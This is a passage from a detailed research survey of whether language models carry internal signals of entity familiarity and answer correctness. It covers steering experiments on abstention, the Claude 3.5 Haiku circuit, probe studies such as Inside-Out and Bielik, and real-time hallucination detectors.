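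*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) later measured how well the two features separate known from unknown entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 800 entities not used to choose the features, the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.75.

### Steering a model into abstaining

Several of these papers use "refusal" to mean abstention, which is separate from refusing a dangerous request. To test whether the features influence abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. With α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the hidden state, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that direction from the model's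 weights, the model declined much less often than normal. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention only slightly.

The effect depends on the steering strength, α. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst, an unknown entity to the model. At an α of 200, it generated a reply that it did not have access to real-time information, and at 400, a reply that it couldn't find anything about him. At 500, its output described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100, it produced an instruction to associate him with baseball.

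The autoencoder was trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that pretraining produces a signal for unfamiliar names and that chat training then teaches the model to use it. If so, developers would only have to connect an existing signal to the model's behaviour.

The features also affect recall. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, carry attributes such as "Raptors" and "NBA" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-entity direction made such heads attend less to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction made them attend more. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, it did so for only one of the ten, but the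 second-best unknown-entity feature worked better.

These experiments show that steering along the directions changes whether the model abstains, but not that the features track truth. With enough steering, Gemma declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player whose details it could recall, and it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would normally have declined to discuss. Steering changed these responses without changing what was true about the players. The scoring also counted only how often the model declined, not whether the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

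### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found related features in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced how they affect one another. They trained a network with 30 million features to imitate the output of the model's MLPs. They could then graph which features raised or lowered the activation of others on a single prompt. Because such a graph describes the imitating network, they tested its predictions by intervening in the real model.

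The main example is Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognize. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definite record of him.

In the second case, the graph contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect, and the model apologises instead. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so abstention appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate this group further.

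If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline to answer, and interesting effects generally required activations far above those in the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

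The method also gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are ones where it worked. These cases show that the circuit operates on some prompts, but not how often it determines whether Haiku abstains.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The same study traced an error that this circuit fails to prevent. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

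Several of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The model had probably recognized Karpathy's name and answered on that basis, although it could not recall a paper he had written. Activating the features in the Batson question made Haiku invent an answer.

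This is a single case, but it suggests why rare facts about familiar things are difficult. Do and colleagues found that the names of symptoms are far more common in print than their codes. A circuit that responds to familiar names would switch off abstention for questions about those codes. This remains a conjecture, because none of these studies traced a question about a code. The obscure goalkeeper should be an easier case, because her name is as unfamiliar as her birthday. To avoid inventing rare details about a famous person, a model needs a signal of whether its answer is right, as well as whether it recognizes the name.

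### What happens at ordinary strengths

Che and Li asked whether Gemma uses the published features when nobody is steering it. They first repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, with α at 400, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. A language model judged each reply and counted it as an abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. Ferrando and colleagues had instead counted replies that contained stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information", and by that rule the steered figure in the new experiment would have been 92%. The effect is still large, but part of the near-total abstention in the original study may come from its scoring.

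The researchers then compared the steering strength with the feature's normal range. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering method raises it to about 118. When the researchers set it to 15.5, a high but normal value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to 118 raised abstention by 12 points, much less than the 46 points from the published method, because they now changed the feature only at the last token of the name.

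A stricter test uses pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity of the same type. Gemma declined to answer the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. If the unknown-entity feature were responsible for the whole difference, copying its value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question should raise abstention by 27.7 points. It raised abstention by about 3.4 points, or 12% of the difference. Copying the known-entity feature raised it by about 1.4 points, or 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. With only 148 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected one that explained most of the difference.

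A comparison of different names for the same thing gave a similar result. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none of it. So the hidden state at the name contains information that helps the model recall the fact, but this feature carries very little of it.

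Changing one direction at one token can be enough to affect a model's behavior. As a control, Che and Li set a direction for refusing on instruction to a normal value at a single token, which raised refusals by 29 points. Gemma may still spread its familiarity signal over several features, tokens and layers, in which case each feature would look unimportant by itself.

To allow for this, they also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities.

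| Model and direction | Share of the difference in abstention gained by copying the "unknown" value in | Share lost by copying the "known" value in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference of averages | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference of averages | 89% | 7% |

In Llama, a normal value of the broader direction is almost enough to produce abstention, but removing the direction changes little, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, abstention depends on the direction but also needs something else. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction found in one model will have the same role in another.

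Some signals that distinguish unfamiliar names don't affect how often a model abstains, even when strongly amplified. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer. The difference between the average hidden states for invented and real names separated the two groups perfectly, but adding this difference as a steering direction made the model decline less often and fabricate more.

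One direction did work. The team built it mostly from the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", with a smaller contribution from refusal words such as "cannot". It raised abstention from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about plausible inventions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora", with one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. The exact abstention rates are uncertain because the sample was small. The result suggests that influencing the words that begin a refusal is easier than making the model act on its recognition of a name.

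### Refusal openings that end in answers

Making a model begin its reply like a refusal doesn't guarantee that it will abstain. Kazei studied three small chat models at the moment just before they begin to reply, using ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 concern events after the training data ended.

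The test includes obscure questions because, with only easy old questions and new ones, almost every question the model can't answer would mention a recent year. A probe that appears to detect ignorance might then only be detecting the year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that saw only the question, including its words, length, topic and any year it mentioned. Only a probe's margin over the best of these classifiers counts as evidence of information that the model has added.

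The margin in accuracy for telling an upcoming abstention from an upcoming wrong answer was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama margin is within the variation between test splits. The probe's AUROC on Qwen was 0.94, which looks more impressive than the margin because the question's wording already predicts much of the outcome.

The signal in Qwen appears to reflect the model's next word more than its knowledge. Nearly all of its abstentions begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promotes most are all forms of "as". As Kazei points out, a hidden state one step before the output has to contain the next word in some form.

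Qwen abstained 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended. It answered all 153 questions about obscure older facts and got 102 wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. It apparently abstains in response to recent dates, not gaps in its memory, so abstention would not prevent it from inventing a birthday for the goalkeeper.

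Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state along the probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model write the rest of its reply normally. The table shows the results for 30 questions the model had got wrong and 30 it had got right.

| Push, relative to the length of the hidden state | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become abstentions | Right answers that stay right | Right answers that become wrong |
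|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% | 33% |

A strong push on the hidden states made every reply to the first group open like a refusal, but only 30% were abstentions. The rest gave answers, since an opening such as "As of 2024" can introduce either. When Kazei forced the model to begin with such an opening without changing its hidden states, about a third of the replies again became abstentions. The push therefore seems to determine the first word, and the model then continues from that word as it would without the push.

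At a strength of 0.9, the push turned right answers into wrong ones at as high a rate as it turned wrong answers into abstentions, so Kazei's description of the right answers as largely resistant is too favorable. A developer who applied the push to every question would lose many correct answers for a modest reduction in errors.

Pushing the other way turned 77% of Qwen's abstentions into wrong answers, so the model had not been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, a push no larger in magnitude than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. A much stronger push did so for 87%. Of the questions about recent events that Llama failed to answer correctly, it declined 97.5%, which left too few wrong answers for a proper test.

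The answer key has errors. For example, an automated audit found 22 questions about recent events with a wrong answer or a false premise. These errors can affect which replies count as wrong, but not which count as abstentions.

The results also suggest that not all models abstain by default. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs a cue to abstain, the opposite of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Gemma 2 2B may be more like Qwen, since without steering it answered about two-thirds of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities. Kazei suspects that the difference comes from post-training. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise have answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

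### Replications in larger models

Most of these experiments used models with between one and nine billion parameters, and steering often had a weaker effect in the larger ones. Ferrando and colleagues found smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention. Galeone and colleagues could not get a comparable effect in Gemma 2 9B with the method that worked in the smaller model.

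Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for features in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The familiarity signal was again strongest in the middle layers, and the best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. But steering with that feature did not make the model's abstentions match its knowledge any better.

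Removing 200 features at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model worse. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to zero. A starting rate of 8% is very low for entities that the model supposedly knows, so the test must have been hard or the grading strict. Even so, the large effect looked like success until the replies were checked, which shows why researchers need to read the answers as well as count how often a model declines.

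An ordinary linear probe in the same model reached an AUROC of 0.89, statistically indistinguishable from that of the autoencoder feature. This fits the argument of Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for than for detecting or steering ones researchers can already name. Ferrando and colleagues' features helped establish that a model represents familiarity, but a developer who only wants to detect it can train a simpler probe.

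Other results are more encouraging. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found directions that changed how readily models fabricate facts about unknown entities, with little disruption to their other behaviour. Yang et al. (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, built steering into training and report fewer hallucinations, including in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training changes the weights, so a model can learn to use a signal it did not use before. CASAL could therefore work even if, as Che and Li found, the published features contribute little to abstention in an unmodified model.

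## Probe studies of recognizing a name versus being right about it

Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues found features that respond to names. These features give a familiarity signal, which is internal information about whether a model recognizes an entity. But a user needs to know whether a particular answer is right, and internal information about that is a correctness signal. A probe that reads only familiarity can still score well at detecting wrong answers, because models make many of their errors about names they hardly know.

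Suppose a model answers ten questions about a famous scientist, eight of them correctly, and ten about the goalkeeper, all of them wrongly. A detector that uses only the name gives every answer about the goalkeeper the same high risk score and every answer about the scientist the same low one. Pairing each of the 12 wrong answers with each of the 8 right ones makes 96 pairs. The detector ranks the wrong answer higher in the 80 pairs that involve the goalkeeper, and the other 16 are ties. If a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 88/96, or 0.92. But among the ten answers about the scientist, the AUROC is only 0.5, because the detector can't tell the two wrong answers from the eight right ones.

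### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe to estimate, from an entity's name alone, what share of questions about the entity a model would answer correctly. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name. The probe's input was the hidden state at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not been trained on.

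Across six models, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy. A similar probe predicted the share of true claims in biographies that two of the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy, but a few very popular pages dominate the raw counts, so this somewhat understates how well page views predict accuracy. When the researchers used the logarithm of page views, it did almost as well as the probe for one model's biographies (0.65 against 0.66). The probe did better in every other comparison.

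The estimate also rises when a model learns more. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's estimate by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the estimates for them hardly changed. When the researchers passed the hidden states for 85 of these other subjects from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model had kept the information but its later layers no longer used it, so a high estimate does not guarantee a right answer.

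The probe's main limitation is that it gives each entity a single score. In Gottesman and Geva's example, the probe estimates that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but this score can't show that the model lacks a specific fact, such as which military academy he attended.

### Familiarity and reliability in four Polish models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and reliability on the same names in four Polish Bielik models of increasing size, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that sounded plausibly Polish, such as "Roman Lewandowicz". The prompt asked in Polish who the person was, or what the city was, and requested a one-sentence answer.

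Brzezinka started from the idea that recalling a fact should strongly activate a few neurons, while inventing one should spread activity more widely. To measure the spread, take the activations of the neurons in one MLP layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Square each activation and divide it by the sum of the squares to get that neuron's share of the activity, p. The inverse participation ratio is then

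IPR = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If one neuron has all the activity, the IPR is 1. If four neurons share it equally, the IPR is 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4. Dividing 1 by the IPR therefore gives the effective number of active neurons. The other measure, spectral entropy, is

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

This is 0 for a single active neuron and ln 4 (about 1.39) for four equally active ones. Both measures require one pass through the model and no labelled examples.

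The better of the two measures separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every kind of entity and every model size. A linear probe, which does need labelled examples, reached 0.99 to 1.00. The table compares the results for athletes with how many of the 42 famous athletes each model got right in all five sampled answers.

| Bielik model | AUROC of the better spread measure, famous vs invented | AUROC of the probe, famous vs invented | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
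|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, though it gave no fully correct set of answers under strict grading. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented honours, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict grading also failed some answers because the software had cut them off, but reliability rose steeply with model size under lenient grading too. One Claude model did both gradings. Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones, so these scores can't show whether larger models keep getting better at recognizing names.

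Brzezinka picked the best layer and the better measure for each model after seeing the results, which can inflate a score. When Brzezinka repeated the whole selection with shuffled labels, 95% of the scores fell below about 0.71. Choosing the layer on half of the athletes and testing it on the other half gave scores of 0.93 to 0.97. The spread measures also require a limit on extreme activations. Of the four settings tried on the smallest model, Brzezinka's gave the highest score, 0.94, while the others gave about 0.90. The effect is therefore real, but the highest scores are somewhat inflated.

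The spread measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well as from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so they don't merely detect that an invented name is an odd string of letters. They separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.82, which suggests that they mostly detect whether the model is familiar with a name rather than whether the person exists. This is mostly an advantage for abstention, since the model should decline to give a birthday for both the goalkeeper and Roman Lewandowicz.

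The signal also carries over between kinds of entity. Probes trained on one kind and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The worst cases, as low as about 0.64, all involved cities, for which the prompt asked "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used "What do you know about" for both writers and cities, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. A developer would therefore have to train such a probe on varied wording.

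A correctness signal would have to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, and the results on this were inconsistent. For the 11B model, a probe told the 9 athletes with at least one wrong answer from the 33 others with an AUROC of 0.93. For the smallest model, where the most even split was 23 against 19, the probe reached only 0.58. With so few athletes, trying every layer can produce a high score by luck, and Brzezinka calls the 0.93 suggestive. On the 11B model, the spread measures did no better than the uncertainty of the first answer token. The study found no reliable correctness signal, but it was too small to rule one out.

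Comparing five sampled answers seemed to detect errors better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But this test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. As with the scientist and the goalkeeper, a signal that tracked only familiarity could also score well on such a mixture.

The Bielik models almost never abstained. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people. Two answers were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was a hedge. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention. But Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones, so a model of about this size can abstain mainly on unfamiliar names. Brzezinka plausibly attributes the difference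 to how developers tuned the models, but the study did not vary the tuning.

Newer commercial models also sometimes claim to recognize people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about 5%. The study recorded only the models' replies, not their hidden states, which may have contained a better signal.

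### Wrong answers that look like recall

A model may have seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together so often that it gives Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination, because the model draws on something it learned about the subject. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

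To tell the two apart, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model of similar size 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata. They then stopped the rest of the prompt from attending to the name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. They classified an error as associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

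Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct answers. The hidden states of the names were about equally large, and a similar amount of information moved from the name to the end of the prompt. In unassociated errors, the name contributed much less, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt depended mostly on wording that was the same for everyone, such as "The birth date of … is". These hidden states therefore formed a cluster. At layer 25 of Llama, their average similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 among correct answers and 0.2 among associated errors. A probe can easily find this cluster, but it has little information to separate an error from a correct answer when both involve the same kind of recall.

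The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

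Page views reach 0.87 on unassociated errors without using the model or its answer, so much of what the probes detect in these errors may be the subject's obscurity. On associated errors, page views and answer probabilities are no better than guessing. The probes do slightly better, so they may be detecting a weak signal of whether the answer is correct.

Some of this result is unsurprising given how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They called an error associated only if the name influenced it more than the name influenced the average correct answer, so attention to the name was bound to be a poor way of telling associated errors from correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that experiments on the hidden states led to the same conclusion. Those experiments are not fully independent evidence, since the hidden state at the end of the prompt depends on what attention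 brings there. The similarity between the names' own hidden states is better evidence, because the model computes them before that transfer.

Associated errors were most common for popular people. In the least popular of three groups, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Even there, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones, so a model often recognizes a name but gives an answer that has little connection to it.

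Training a model to abstain ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When the researchers instead trained it to decline questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

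### The case for a correctness signal

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is an influential source for the view that models contain information about whether their answers are right. The researchers placed probes at different points in a model's reply and found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe there separated a Mistral chat model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the reply.

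A probe at the end of the question, before there was an answer to check, already reached 0.76. Much of the 0.85 could therefore reflect how familiar the subject was or how hard the question was. The difference of 0.09 better indicates what the answer adds. In a Llama 3 chat model, the difference was 0.06.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. Probes in four models had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This fits the later findings of Cheang and colleagues, since a strong false association should produce the same error repeatedly. However, Orgad and colleagues did not test for associations.

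Probes for correctness also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a detector that used only the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require a similar skill, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have separate signals for different skills and no universal signal for truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that even superficial changes to a statement's wording or format make probes for truth perform worse.

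### Ranking answers to the same question

The best evidence for a correctness signal comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, because they compared different answers to the same question. Every candidate answer concerns the same subject, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain why a probe ranks the right one higher. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as

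K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The ranking can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe that reads its hidden states after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. If the probe's ranking is better, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

In one question, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

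The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The probe ranked answers better than any output-based method for every model and every kind of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. Among the output-based methods, asking the model whether an answer was true worked much better than using the probability of generating that answer.

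For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the right answer also had to have a probability below 0.01. Luck may account for some of these cases. With only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random order would put a single right answer first one time in five. Questions about authors and spouses should have far more wrong candidates, so luck probably can't explain all the cases.

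Using this knowledge is harder than detecting it. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but for some questions the model never produced it.

### What hidden knowledge could be

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that models often store a fact but can recall it only in certain contexts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, judging only by the models' replies. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject.

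GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. The best models stored popular and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly. Rarity may therefore make a fact harder to retrieve even when the model has learned it.

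The result depends on where the facts came from. Developers are likely to train on Wikipedia, so even its rare facts may appear in the training data more often than a page number in an obscure journal. The test for knowledge is also strict, because a model fails if it can answer a question in one direction but not the other. The study shows that models can produce these facts in a helpful context, but it doesn't show that they have a signal for when an answer is wrong.

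A probe that predicts whether a model will be right may not be detecting anything specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. On full test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard for any model.

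Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, but on mathematics they had none. This is evidence of a small signal that only the model itself contains. But the probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, so the advantage could come from a familiarity signal alone, if one model had seen a name that the other had not.

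In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that most of the apparently hidden knowledge in a test of logical conclusions was already present in the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

### A famous scientist's obscure paper

Suppose a famous scientist published a short paper in the proceedings of a minor conference in 1987. The paper begins on page 214, but only a few reference lists include that number. A user asks a chatbot for the paper's first page number, which the chatbot has never learned.

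The scientist's name is familiar, so Gottesman and Geva's probe would give a high score. It would give the same score if the user had asked for the scientist's birthplace. Brzezinka's measures come from the end of the prompt, so they could in principle respond to the rest of the question. But the Bielik study asked only one general question about each entity, so it can't show whether they would. In a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiar name would also tend to suppress abstention, as Karpathy's name apparently did in the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues.

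The model might then answer 301, the first page of the scientist's most cited article. This would be an associated hallucination, because the model has recalled a real number connected with the scientist. Its hidden states would probably look much like those behind a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues tested probes on such errors and found an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69.

Or the model might answer 112 because that looks like a page number. If the name contributed little to the choice, the error would be unassociated, and the hidden state just before the answer might reveal it even though the name is famous. The AUROC of 0.93 for such errors comes from a mixture of famous and obscure people. Page views alone reached 0.87 on that mixture, but they would be useless here because the scientist's page has many visitors. The relevant figure is the AUROC for unassociated errors about popular people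 only. Cheang and colleagues could calculate it from their existing data, since about a third of Llama's answers about the most popular group were errors of this kind.

A probe like the one Gekhman and colleagues used in *Inside-Out* could score 112, 214 and 301 as candidate answers. If the model had never stored 214, the probe could not be expected to favour it, but the model could still abstain as long as all three scores were low. *Inside-Out* tested whether a probe ranks the answers to one question correctly, which it can do even if its scores are not comparable across questions. In the Volvo example, the top-ranked answer was right but scored only 0.465, so a model that declined to answer whenever the best score was below 0.5 would have withheld it.

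## Detector tests on invented names, dates, citations and codes

The probes in the previous section mostly judged short answers to single questions, but a chatbot may write a whole page about the famous scientist that gets the conference name right and includes an invented page number. A useful detector has to flag only the page number, preferably as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such detectors in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* and tested them on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

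### Labelling the specifics in long answers

To train such a detector, the researchers needed long answers with every false detail marked. They took 2,280 requests for factual information from an existing set, LongFact, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, LongFact++. The new requests were for material such as biographies, accounts of famous court cases and research summaries with references. Because the researchers asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible, the answers probably contain more fabrications than ordinary ones.

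Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each specific detail and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. A detail counted as supported only if it was real and correct in its context. The researchers treated details with either of the other two labels as fabrications.

A person independently labelled 50 of the specifics and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, the team planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered specifics it examined. It missed errors only when it didn't pick out the words that contained them.

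Counting unverifiable specifics as fabrications could bias the labels against rare facts. If the goalkeeper's birthday appears only in a printed match programme, a web search won't find it, and the true date counts as a fabrication. Claude was also instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims. A detector could therefore score well partly by learning to flag obscure details, whether or not they are true. The Wikipedia check can't show how often true details are mislabelled this way, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to find.

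### A probability for every token

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe that reads the hidden state of every token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are the weights and the constant that the probe learns, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabrication. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced h.

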